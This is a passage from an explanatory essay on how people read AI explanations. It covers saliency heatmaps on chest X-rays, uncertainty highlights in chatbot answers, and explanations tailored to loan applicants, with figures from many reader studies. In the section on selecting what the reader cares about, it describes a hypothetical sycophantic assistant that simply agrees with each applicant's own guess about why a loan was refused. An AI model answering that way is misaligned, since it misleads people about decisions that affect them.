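A highlighted word at least has a meaning of its own. A heatmap colours pixels, and a single pixel means nothing, so the reader has to work out what the coloured area has to do with the answer. Much of the research concerns medical scans, where software may show a heatmap beside each finding so that a doctor can notice if the model relied on the wrong place. (Researchers also call these pictures saliency maps.)

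### From gradient to colour

Suppose a model gives a chest X-ray a high score for pneumonia. The simplest heatmap starts from the gradient, which measures how fast the score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter:

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

Here $x$ is the image and $S$ is the score. Software calculates this for every pixel.

The gradient measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly, but readers will probably assume that a strongly coloured pixel contributed a lot to the score. If a white patch has already raised the score as far as it can, making it slightly brighter changes nothing, so its gradient is close to zero even if the patch decided the result. One remedy is to multiply each gradient by the pixel's brightness. Black pixels then get zero whatever the model does, so the outline of the body starts to appear in the heatmap.

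The next step is colouring. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, drew their maps in two ways, one with different colours for positive and negative values and one that ignored the sign. This invented example follows four pixels through the second way:

| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C | Pixel D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +2 | −4 | +1 | 0 |
| Sign removed | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
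| Stretched to full colour | 50% | 100% | 25% | 0% |

Pixel B ends up with the strongest colour, although brightening that pixel would lower the pneumonia score. Scaling the colours separately for each image also hides how large the values are, as separate scaling does in bar charts.

Raw gradient maps tend to look like scattered dots. A method called SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image many times, makes a map of each noisy copy and averages the maps:

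$$E_{\text{smooth}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x + g_i)$$

Here $g_i$ is the noise added to copy $i$. Averaging merges the dots into patches that look as if the model had picked out an object. But the average describes how the model responds to $N$ noisy copies of the patient's X-ray, not to the X-ray itself.

Grad-CAM, a widely used alternative, works on a much coarser grid. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) describes how it works in a standard image network. The network reduces an X-ray of 320 by 320 pixels to a grid of 10 by 10 cells, each with 1,024 numbers describing what the network detected there. Grad-CAM weights these numbers by how much they affect the score and adds them up to get one value per cell. It then sets negative values to zero and enlarges the grid to the size of the X-ray, blending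 the values between cells.

Enlarging the heatmap therefore turns 100 values into 102,400 coloured pixels, and a neat oval around a spot on the lung may get its shape from this enlargement. Areas that counted against pneumonia get no colour, and neither do areas that made no difference.

In this kind of network, the cell values have an exact relationship to the score before the software removes the negative ones:

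$$\sum_{u,v} M(u,v) = HW\,(z - b)$$

$M(u,v)$ is the value of a cell, $HW$ is the number of cells (100), $z$ is the score and $b$ is a constant. The total therefore shows how strong the evidence was, but stretching the colours usually removes that information.

### Where the evidence is, and what it is

Readers need to know which feature of a highlighted area the model used, and even a perfectly faithful heatmap doesn't show this. Suppose the colour covers a white patch in the lower right lung. The model may have responded to the patch's brightness, its blurred edge, its texture or a wire lying across it. These are all in the same place, so they would produce much the same map. A doctor is likely to assume the model used whichever feature she would have used herself.

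*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows that, for a photograph of a husky, the heatmap for the label "Siberian husky" looks much like the one for "transverse flute". Anyone shown only the first would probably find it convincing because it highlights the dog. Rudin concludes that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can understand directly.

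Sometimes a heatmap helps people just by showing them where to look. *Cardiac Rhythm Device Identification Using Neural Networks* describes two pacemaker models that most cardiologists have difficulty telling apart on an X-ray. The heatmap marked the part where they differed most clearly, and people then found it easy to distinguish them. They worked out the difference for themselves, which was possible because the part was small and had a clear shape. Marking a hazy area of lung helps a reader much less.

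### Randomisation tests

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heatmaps depend on what a model has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. Once all the weights are random, nothing the model learned about birds remains, so a heatmap that explained why it answered "bird" should change completely.

When researchers randomized a model's weights, plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same picture however much of the model was randomized. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network. A later paper, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified does respond to random weights.

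Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Its map of a bird photograph still showed the bird's shape after the researchers randomised the weights in several blocks of layers. The pixels also kept a similar order of importance if the researchers ignored the plus and minus signs on their values. With the signs included, the order stopped resembling the original almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Someone looking at a map that ignored signs could therefore have missed the change.

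In a second test, the researchers trained models on images with shuffled labels. The models memorised the labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still coloured most of a handwritten zero, much as it would for a model trained on the correct labels.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the failed maps to the output of an edge detector, software that traces outlines without using any model. An outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the answer "bird". They thought an analyst could mistake some of the failed maps for legitimate ones, but they did not test this with readers.

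### Chest X-rays at a new hospital

A map can pass the randomisation test and still not help people find the model's mistakes. Chapagai and colleagues trained two models on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi, which they counted as one site. One model was a convolutional network, the kind described above, and the other was a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. Each made 303,768 decisions about whether a finding was present. Grad-CAM maps from both models changed when the researchers randomised the weights.

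The models were wrong in 47% to 66% of the cases where they reported a finding, so a warning sign would have been useful. The researchers tested whether the heatmap could provide one by measuring how much of the colour fell on the chest:

$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{\text{share of the colour on the chest}}{\text{share of the image the chest fills}}$$

If the chest fills 60% of the image and has 90% of the colour, the enrichment is 1.5. Evenly spread colour gives 1.

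For the convolutional network with Grad-CAM, the table shows the chance that a correct finding scored higher than a wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. The last column uses the model's confidence, which is how far its score was above the cut-off for reporting a finding.

| Site | Enrichment | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

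For the transformer, enrichment was between 0.52 and 0.54 at all three sites. Two other explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, gave similar results on smaller samples. Much of the better result in Hanoi came from the mix of findings there. Among cases with the same finding, enrichment was typically close to chance.

Combining enrichment with confidence didn't help either. At the same confidence, findings with concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong at the training hospital but more often right in Hanoi. A warning system fitted to both measures at the training hospital therefore did worse in Hanoi than one that used confidence alone. In Hanoi, keeping the more confident half of the convolutional network's findings cut the share that were wrong from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment cut it only to 50%.

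Chapagai and colleagues offer the plausible reason that a confident mistake, like a correct answer, comes from strong evidence in the chest for the finding.

This result leaves open whether heatmaps can reveal errors. A radiologist might notice that the colour is on healthy lung beside a tumour rather than on the tumour itself, a difference that enrichment doesn't measure. Grad-CAM often missed the right spot. At Stanford, its strongest point fell inside the area that radiologists had marked for 57.5% of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer, compared with 88.8% for other radiologists. The researchers ran no reader study, so nobody knows whether doctors at a new hospital would have caught more or fewer errors with these maps.

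### Heatmaps from medical chatbots

Vision-language models can answer typed questions about an image. Software often explains their answers with a map of "attention", the weight the model gives to each part of the image as it writes. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, checked such maps on chest X-rays in three ways:

- whether the colour overlapped boxes that radiologists had drawn more than it overlapped boxes placed elsewhere
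- how much of the colour fell inside radiologists' detailed outlines
- whether the coloured areas were those that changed the answer when the researchers covered them, one small square at a time

Every vision-language model whose maps were tested failed at least one check. No method put more than 22% of a model's colour inside the outlines. For three versions of MedGemma, a medical model, and for the general-purpose Qwen3-VL, areas with more colour tended to matter slightly less to the answer (correlations from −0.05 to −0.17). On a second set of X-rays, the correlations for MedGemma were about +0.06, so the colour was probably almost unrelated to how much an area mattered.

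A third model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.14. But it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so the image had hardly any effect for a heatmap to explain.

Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that these heatmaps are at fault, not the tests, because two specialised X-ray classifiers passed all three checks. Their detailed results are less conclusive. They give no correlation for the classifiers on the covering test, which produced the most damaging evidence against the chatbots. One classifier put 21% of its colour inside the outlines, about the same as the best chatbot. It also passed a separate test of revealing and deleting coloured pixels, but beat random colouring by only 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1.

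A bad heatmap doesn't prove that the model used the wrong evidence. The researchers couldn't extract an attention map from CheXagent, a chatbot for chest X-rays, so they covered the areas radiologists had boxed. On one set of images, this affected CheXagent's answers much more than covering an area of the same size elsewhere, but on another set it made no clear difference.

Sadanandan and Behzadan call the chatbots' maps "reassuring but not faithful". They tested whether the maps were faithful, but no readers took part, so "reassuring" is an assumption.

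### What readers do with heatmaps

The best-known reader study is Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*. In each part of the study, 50 crowd workers judged a model's predictions from one kind of explanation. The researchers hid the names of the predicted categories, so that people couldn't simply recognise the object and check the answer. With Grad-CAM heatmaps, people believed these shares of the predictions:

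| | Bird species | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction right | 72.4% | 70.8% |
| Prediction wrong | 67.2% | 55.2% |

Kim, Meister and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions. People in their study believed most of the wrong predictions while looking at heatmaps that were supposed to help them notice errors. But the study doesn't show that heatmaps raised belief, because nobody judged predictions without an explanation. With the names hidden, a person without a heatmap would have had nothing to judge.

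In another task, people saw heatmaps for four possible bird species and picked the one they thought was correct. They were right 71% of the time when the model was right and 26% when it was wrong, where guessing would give 25%. When asked instead to pick the species the model had chosen, they succeeded on 54% of its wrong predictions. The heatmaps therefore helped people identify the model's prediction, but not judge whether it was correct.

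People still valued the explanations. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it for low-risk uses, and 11 points more accurate for high-risk uses.

Changing a heatmap's colour scheme doesn't seem to make people more accurate. Labarta and colleagues tested three schemes and found that people judged only 51% of predictions correctly overall, with about the same accuracy for each scheme. The 78 participants who reported impaired vision, most of them colour-blind, were as accurate as the others but less confident, and found the task harder. The gap in confidence was wider with Cividis, a scheme designed for people with colour-blindness, than with a plain blue, white and red scheme.

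Experts can be much less trusting. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) showed seven radiologists five heatmaps from a model that detects a muscle disease on MRI scans. One complained of "too many areas highlighted outside the region of interest", and another thought the colour scale didn't line up with the scan. None agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant areas. Five said they distrusted the model and the other two leaned towards distrust, although it classified about 95% of scans correctly.

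The radiologists had good reason to distrust the maps, because blurring the areas with the most colour affected the model's output, on average, about as much as blurring those with the least. But whether a map was "off-target" also depended on which radiologist was judging. For one map, the share of the colour inside the area a radiologist had marked ranged from none to 84%. The study collected comments and ratings but didn't test whether the maps helped anyone find an error, so it can't show whether the radiologists' distrust would have led to better diagnoses.

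Smoother maps get better ratings. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps of small photographs and pictures of clothes. Instead of smoothing the finished maps, the researchers changed how they trained the models. One model had ordinary training, one learned from images altered to fool it, and one had the second kind of training plus a step that blurred its internal signals. Ratings ran from 1 to 5, and the accuracy figures are for the photographs:

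| Training | Enough information | Trust in the classification | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 90.9% |
| Altered images | 2.99 | 3.08 | 80.5% |
| Altered images and blurring | 3.33 | 3.14 | 80.8% |

The students gave the lowest trust ratings to the model that was right most often. The other two had strengths that could justify more trust, but the students saw only the maps and couldn't have known about them. Those models were far more robust to images altered to fool them, and their maps did at least as well on a test of faithfulness for these photographs. Because the models differed as well as the maps, Bhusal and colleagues can't show what smoothing alone does to trust. They also didn't ask the students to predict an output or find a mistake.

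### Finding a marker in the corner

The strongest case for heatmaps is that they can expose a model that gets the right answer for a bad reason. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that recognised horses partly by a source tag in the corner of many horse photographs. An X-ray model could similarly learn to rely on a hospital's label if that hospital treats sicker patients. A heatmap that highlights such a label is enough to raise suspicion, even though it doesn't show which property of the label the model used.

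Heatmaps are best at revealing a misleading feature when it is separate from the thing the model should examine. *Machine learning modeling practices to support the principles of AI and ethics* describes a skin-cancer model that learned to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of malignancy, because clinicians had put rulers beside the lesions that already worried them. Colour on the ruler would be easy to notice. If a model that reads chest scans relied on the contrast typical of one hospital's scanner, the evidence would be spread over the whole image, and the colour could still fall on the lungs.

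Heatmaps may also rarely highlight an odd place, even when the model is wrong. Around half or more of the findings that Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional network reported were wrong, but fewer than 3% of all its findings had heatmaps less concentrated on the chest than evenly spread colour would be. A doctor who looked only for colour outside the chest would have missed nearly all of the mistakes.

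Developers are better placed than doctors to use heatmaps this way. One map describes how the model responds to small changes in one image, as *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* points out, so it is little guide to the model's general behaviour. A developer can look through hundreds of maps, notice that they repeatedly highlight the label, then cover the label and see whether the model's answers change. A doctor with one patient's scan can't look for a pattern, and if the map highlights the lung, she still doesn't know whether the finding is right. None of the reader studies above planted a marker like the label to see who would notice it.

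## Marking the uncertain parts of an answer

Software can mark the part of an answer most likely to be wrong with a phrase such as "I'm not sure", a percentage or a colour, so that readers know where to check. This differs from a heatmap, which marks what a model responded to. Whether the marks help depends on where they are placed and how readers interpret the unmarked text.

### What words, percentages and colours convey

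Suppose a language model summarises the applicant's file for the loan officer and writes, "Her first credit card dates from 3 May 2024." The file supports the year, but the model has guessed the day and month.

If the summary gave the date as "probably 3 May 2024", the officer would know it was uncertain but not which part to doubt. Ellinger and Groh (2026) raise this objection to words like "probably" in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*. They propose leaving out the doubtful detail, so the summary would give only the year. They sampled 20 responses to each question, picked the most precise answer that at least 16 of them shared, and trained models to give that answer directly. All four models became more accurate on dates. Vaguer answers are easier to get right, but the models also did better on a score that rewards precision.

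Words of doubt change how much people believe an answer, as Steyvers and colleagues found, but the size of the effect is hard to predict. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 92% when it began "I'm quite sure it's". These are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements for each phrase, but few writers would expect a 40-point gap between "pretty sure" and "quite sure".

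Readers have to guess what a percentage measures, even though it looks more exact. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about labels such as "85%". Some took the number as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

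The researchers then showed 5,151 American adults a single chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Some answers came with a percentage (85% or 30%), and others with a label or sentence expressing high or low confidence. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 and those marked low-confidence at 3.62. The type of mark made no significant difference. When people learned that the answer was wrong, their trust fell by 1.4 points on average, and Warren, Eser and colleagues report that it fell most when the wrong answer had been marked high-confidence. But people only looked at a screenshot, so the experiment measured their impressions and not whether the marks led them to check the answer.

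Colour can mark the uncertain part of an answer without making the sentence longer. If an AI system gives a date as "3 May 2024" but only the year is certain, it can colour "3 May" and leave "2024" plain. Like other highlights, the colour doesn't show readers what might be wrong, so it needs a short note, such as "the file gives only the year".

### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested two kinds of hedge on 404 Americans, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from an invented AI search engine that was right half the time. One of these groups saw no hedges. For the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but…"). A fourth group had no AI. Everyone could search the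 web.

| Group | People correct when the AI was right | People correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges raised overall accuracy from 64% to 73%. Impersonal hedges raised it to 68%, which was not a significant improvement. Readers of first-person hedges more often blamed the uncertainty on the system's own limits (21% versus 7%), while readers of impersonal hedges more often blamed it on a hard question or conflicting information. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again.

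The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong and could only make people more careful. In the impersonal group, a hedge raised the share of people who were correct from 33% to 48% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 95% to 83% when the AI was right. On these figures, random hedges improve people's accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. If the AI is more accurate than that, hedges help only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

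### Measurements in red and green

The uncertainty marks did appear in the right place in an experiment by Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), reported in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. They asked 120 people to choose delivery vehicles by comparing cargo space with length, using a search tool based on GPT-3. Each person compared three pairs of vehicles, and in the last comparison the tool's first reply often gave a wrong figure for cargo space.

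One group saw each measurement in green if the model had given that number a probability above 50%, and in red otherwise. Another group saw only the red marks. On the last comparison, the groups did as follows:

| Marks on the measurements | Chose the right vehicle |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Red and green | 58% |
| Red only | 53% |

The marks worked by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among those whose first question covered the whole comparison, 15 of 31 people with marks asked a useful follow-up, compared with 2 of 19 without. On the previous comparison, where the figures were generally right, 5 of 24 people with marks did so. The marks therefore led to some unnecessary checking, but to much more checking where it was needed. With about 40 people per group, the difference between 58% and 53% is too small to show that green marks added anything.

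Two features of the experiment made success easier. The researchers chose a comparison where the wrong figure was likely to have a low probability, and so to appear in red. They also gave the model the correct measurements for every later question, so people could usually correct the mistake just by asking again.

### Improbable code and code that needs changing

Low probability is often a poor sign of a mistake. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. When a model names a variable in a program, dozens of names may be sensible, so each has a low probability even though none is wrong.

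Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared highlights on improbable tokens with highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to change. Thirty programmers each corrected three faulty programs written by Codex, an early OpenAI model, with a different kind of highlighting for each:

| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to need changing |
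|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (10-minute limit) | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests the finished program passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens that programmers changed | – | 26% | 65% |

Programmers worked significantly faster with highlights on likely changes than with highlights on improbable tokens, and found them more useful. They also worked faster than with no highlights, but this difference was only marginally significant, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

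The better highlights were close to an answer key, because they marked whatever at least four of six other programmers had changed when correcting the same program. A real tool would have to predict those changes for code that nobody had corrected yet.

Even these highlights missed a problem in a program for writing numbers in base 7. They marked only a stray zero. Deleting it was enough to pass every test, but the program still failed in one case that the tests didn't cover.

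### Whole answers, reasoning steps and single words

A score for a whole answer can't show the reader which part to check, so marking individual parts should be more useful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* with 192 people and eight hard medical questions, half of which the AI got wrong. One group saw no marks, and another saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim with the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw the answer with its less probable words shaded red. Everyone could open links or search the web before deciding.

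| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed, AI right | Agreed, AI wrong | Own final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Single words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

No kind of mark significantly changed accuracy. Shading single words increased agreement with the AI by about six points, whether it was right or wrong. It was right half the time, so the benefit and harm cancelled out. Some people found the shading a useful guide, but others called it "visual noise".

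People who saw the diagram of reasoning steps searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people who saw no marks, and opened links on 32%, compared with 56%. They were also more likely to report relying on the AI, but the diagram didn't change agreement. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the scores as a substitute for checking elsewhere.

That looks less worrying when right and wrong answers are considered separately. When the AI was right, people with the diagram searched on about 16% of questions, against roughly a quarter for people without marks. When it was wrong, both groups searched on about a third. So the diagram seems mostly to have reduced unnecessary searches. People who saw one score for the whole answer also reported searching more when the AI was wrong (51%) than when it was right (40%). For people who saw shaded words or no marks, the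 difference was not significant. The paper's text and table disagree on some of these measures, giving 20% in one and 37% in the other for links opened beside wrong answers in the diagram group.

The difficulty of the questions may explain why better-aimed searching didn't improve accuracy. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the answers right. The people choosing vehicles, by contrast, only had to ask again. The scores may also have been unreliable, since models' confidence scores are often too high. The displays also differed in how the researchers calculated the scores and whether they drew them as a bar, a diagram or shading, as well as in their level of detail.

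### Errors without a mark

Suppose the summary of the applicant's file contains ten claims, two of them false. One is the guessed date, which the software marks in red. The other is a $9,000 debt that belongs to someone else. The model copied that figure from the file and gave it a high probability, so the software leaves it unmarked. An officer who checks only the marked claim corrects the date and accepts the debt.

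Two of the summary's ten claims are false, and the software marks one of them. The unmarked text is somewhat more reliable than the whole summary, since one of its nine claims is false (11% instead of 20%), but the officer treats all nine as true.

Asking a model the same question again may not expose a mistake. Ellinger and Groh note that models can repeat a false association confidently and consistently. If 20 responses all give the same wrong answer, a method based on agreement will treat that answer as certain.

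It isn't clear how often readers take a missing mark for approval. One participant in Kim, Liao and colleagues' study of hedges wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." But the group results don't show a general effect of this kind. When a wrong answer had no hedge, 32.8% of people in the impersonal group and 43.6% in the first-person group still answered correctly, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw hedges. If people had taken a missing hedge as approval, the first two figures should have been clearly lower than the third. The hedges were random, though, so people had little reason to rely on their absence. They might learn to do so with a tool whose marks were usually right.

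How good the marks need to be depends on how much readers relax. Suppose a reader without marks would catch a share $c$ of the false claims. With marks, she catches a share $q$ of the false claims that the software marks and a smaller share $u$ of those it leaves plain. If the software marks a share $s$ of all the false claims, she catches

$$sq + (1-s)u$$

This is more than she would have caught without marks if

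$$s > \frac{c-u}{q-u}$$

If an officer successfully checks every marked claim and ignores the rest, $q$ is 1 and $u$ is 0, so the condition becomes $s > c$. This means the software has to mark a larger share of the errors than she would have found by herself. In the example, it marks half of them, so an officer who normally catches one error in five would catch more with the marks. An officer who normally checks everything and catches 90% would catch fewer, though she would finish sooner.

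Marks can help while covering a smaller share of the errors if the reader still pays some attention to the unmarked text. Suppose a reader would catch 40% of errors without marks, and with them catches 90% of the marked errors and 20% of the others. The marks then help her catch more errors overall if they cover more than about 29% of the errors.

A detection rate also means little unless the reader knows how much of the text the software marks. Marking all ten claims would catch both errors but wouldn't help the officer decide which claims to check first. If the software marks three claims and she has time to check only three, the marked claims need to contain more than 30% of the errors on average, because she would find 30% by checking three at random.

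Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* advises designers to test measures against over-reliance with their own users, because these measures can backfire. The test should include errors that the software fails to mark, and compare how many of these errors people accept with and without the marks. Designers could also try a label beside the summary, such as "Text without a mark may still be wrong."

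## Fitting the explanation to the reader

An explanation that suits a loan officer may be useless to an applicant, and two applicants may misread the same explanation in different ways. A designer can prepare a separate version for each audience, give a short answer with more detail on request, select the facts a reader cares about, or let readers ask questions. Each approach depends on someone, sometimes the reader, correctly guessing what the reader needs.

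### A version for each audience

The lender explains the refused loan in separate versions of this kind for a data scientist, an officer and an applicant. It writes each one in advance, so someone can check it before it goes out.

But a person's role is a poor guide to what she knows. An applicant may be an accountant, and a new officer may never have heard of a "thin file". *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023) cites research that found that experts have trouble estimating what lay people know, and that underestimating it harms communication as much as overestimating it.

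A chatbot can instead guess from the conversation how much the reader knows, but it can guess wrong. If the applicant copies the words "thin file" from a letter into her question, the chatbot may assume she works in the industry and answer in log-odds.

Separate versions can also make it harder for readers to talk to each other. If the applicant calls about "how recently you started borrowing" and the officer's screen shows "thin file", they may not realise they are discussing the same thing. It would help if the officer could open the applicant's version too.

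### A short answer with more behind it

Expandable detail removes the need to guess how much the reader knows, because she opens as much as she wants. However, she has to decide whether to open something before she knows what it contains. Most people who used Theta, the invented assistant, never opened a source, and readers of the plain-language science summaries skipped the limitations section more often than any other.

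The visible part therefore has to be safe for someone who reads nothing else. For the applicant, it has to include the warning that paying off her debt may not be enough. It also has to show how much debt the lender has on record, so that she can spot a mistake. The SHAP values and the choice of baseline can go in the expandable part.

### Selecting what the reader cares about

When people explain something to a friend, they leave out most of the causes. Vivian Lai and colleagues tried to make software do the same in *Selective Explanations* (2023). Their method asks people which of a model's reasons they consider relevant in a small sample of cases, then uses their answers to show only the reasons they are likely to consider relevant in new cases. In their experiments, the method showed promise for reducing over-reliance on the model and improving decisions. Some of the benefit seemed to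 come from letting people give input, regardless of how the software used it.

Showing only the factors readers consider relevant can hide something they ought to see. At the lender whose model used the hour of the night, any sensible officer would call the hour irrelevant. Software that left out such factors would remove the 9-point bar, the only sign of a fault, and the chart would look more reasonable but be less faithful to the model.

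A language model can go further and agree with whatever the reader already believes, which researchers call sycophancy. Suppose one applicant asks, "It was my debt, wasn't it?" and another with the same file asks, "It was my short history, wasn't it?" A sycophantic assistant answers only yes to both. Neither answer is quite false, but each applicant hears only the half of the explanation she already believed.

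An AI system has good reason to select facts that answer a reader's question, but much less reason to select facts that fit her opinion. If she asks about her credit history, the system should discuss it, and if she thinks it doesn't matter, that is a reason to mention it rather than leave it out.

### Follow-up questions

Zhang and colleagues tested what conversation adds to an explanation. Their 120 participants looked at heatmaps and similar pictures explaining the answers of three image classifiers, whose accuracy ranged from 56.5% to 84.1%. The classifiers gave identical answers on the five test images, so participants had to use the explanations to pick the most accurate one. Half of the participants then discussed the explanations by text chat with a human expert whom they believed to be an AI system. The others spent 15 minutes reading about the explanations on their own. Everyone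 then repeated the test.

The people who had the conversation became better at choosing the classifier. They also reported understanding, accepting and trusting the explanations more. Reading alone produced none of these gains, and it lowered acceptance.

This shows what an expert can do, which may be more than a chatbot can. The test is also doubtful because an expert could have helped people simply by suggesting that tidy heatmaps come from accurate models. That rule is unreliable, since students in Bhusal and colleagues' study had the least trust in the heatmaps from the most accurate model.

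A larger problem is that readers have to ask follow-up questions. Theta's users were much less likely to want to ask one about a correct answer when it came with an explanation. People who draw a false conclusion from a chart usually think they already have their answer, so they have little reason to ask.

### Conclusions that the charts did not support

In *Explanation Navigator* (September 2026), Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi examined how people reach such conclusions and whether a chatbot can correct them. They first interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning. Each played someone studying an application for a higher credit limit. A neural network had given the applicant, Alex, a score of 31 out of 100, and he needed 50.

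The participants saw three explanations, one at a time:

- A feature-importance chart showed SHAP values for Alex's score.
- A counterfactual showed the smallest changes that would have got him approved.
- ICE curves (short for "individual conditional expectation"), like the ceteris-paribus profiles described earlier, showed how his score would change if only one input changed.

For each explanation, participants had to say which inputs mattered most, whether a particular input had helped or hurt Alex, what would happen if that input increased, and what he could change to reach 50. No single explanation was enough to answer all four questions.

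Everyone correctly read what each explanation did show. When it didn't contain the answer, they seldom said so, and worked one out from assumptions of their own:

| Explanation | Unsupported assumption | People who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | A bar shows what would happen if the input changed | 4 of 9 |
| Feature importance | The bars show which way to change each input | 3 of 9 |
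| Counterfactual | The inputs that need to change mattered most | 7 of 9 |
| Counterfactual | The direction of the change shows whether the present value helped or hurt | 4 of 9 |
| ICE | The size or shape of a curve shows how much the input mattered | 9 of 9 |
| ICE | The present position on a curve shows whether the value helped or hurt | 6 of 9 |
| ICE | Other applicants would have the same trends | 9 of 9 |

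One participant looked at the inputs with negative bars and concluded that "their values were low and we need to increase them". The refused applicant made a similar mistake when she took the 22-point bar as a promise about paying off her debt.

Xuan and colleagues call these explanations "leaky" because they hide their own workings, but readers need to know something about those workings to use them correctly. The researchers may have missed one leak. All nine participants assumed they could add up the effects of changing several inputs on the ICE curves, and the researchers count this as a supported reading. Adding the effects is valid only if the effect of each input doesn't depend on the others. In the loan example it does, since debt counts for more when the history is short.

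Showing people all three explanations together did not reliably help, although between them the explanations covered every question. People tended to settle on one they liked and use the others to confirm it. One participant used the ICE curves to rank the inputs, saw that the feature-importance chart seemed to agree, and took this as proof of having read the curves correctly.

An ordinary explanation chatbot, which answered each question with a suitable chart, did little better at correcting participants' existing mistakes. One participant read about feature importance and still believed that the inputs in the counterfactual were the important ones. The chatbot gave the right information but didn't say what was wrong with the participant's earlier conclusion.

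### How the Explanation Navigator corrects them

The remedy, called a "refutation text", comes from research on teaching. It states a common mistake, explains why it is wrong and then gives the correct account. This tends to change people's minds more effectively than giving the correct account alone.

The Explanation Navigator applies this to charts. When a reader types a question, a language model identifies what they want to know and compares it with a written description of the chart on screen. The description covers the chart's purpose, how software produces it and what readers can't infer from it. If that chart is enough to answer the question, the system uses it. Otherwise, the system explains why it isn't and shows one that is. Ordinary code calculates the values in the charts, so the language model can't invent them.

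Suppose the refused applicant asked such a system whether paying off her debt would bring her estimate down to 40%. It would reply that the 22 points compare her with the average applicant and don't predict the effect of a change. It would then show her the ICE curve for debt, where her estimate falls below 40% if she owes half as much but is 44% if she owes nothing.

Xuan and colleagues tested the system online with 316 people. Each person saw either feature-importance charts or ICE curves for two sample applicants. One group had only the chart and a brief note on what it showed. Another group could also question a limited version of the chatbot, which explained what a chart couldn't show but never offered a different chart. A third group had the full system.

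The researchers then took the chatbot away and asked ten questions about two new applicants. The chart could answer four of them. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation", and people chose it this often:

| Help before the test | Feature importance | ICE |
|---|---|---|
| Chart only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot explained the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot explained the limits and offered another chart | 65.7% | 60.6% |

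Random guessing would have scored about 28% on the feature-importance questions, so people with only that chart did no better than chance at recognising its limits. The full system raised the score by 37 points for feature importance and 44 points for ICE.

People could have achieved this by choosing "cannot tell" for everything, but the other four questions rule that out. With feature-importance charts, accuracy on those questions rose from 67.6% with the chart only to 79.2% with the limited chatbot and 80.4% with the full system. (The paper's overall averages for these charts don't match its separate scores, so only the separate scores appear here.)

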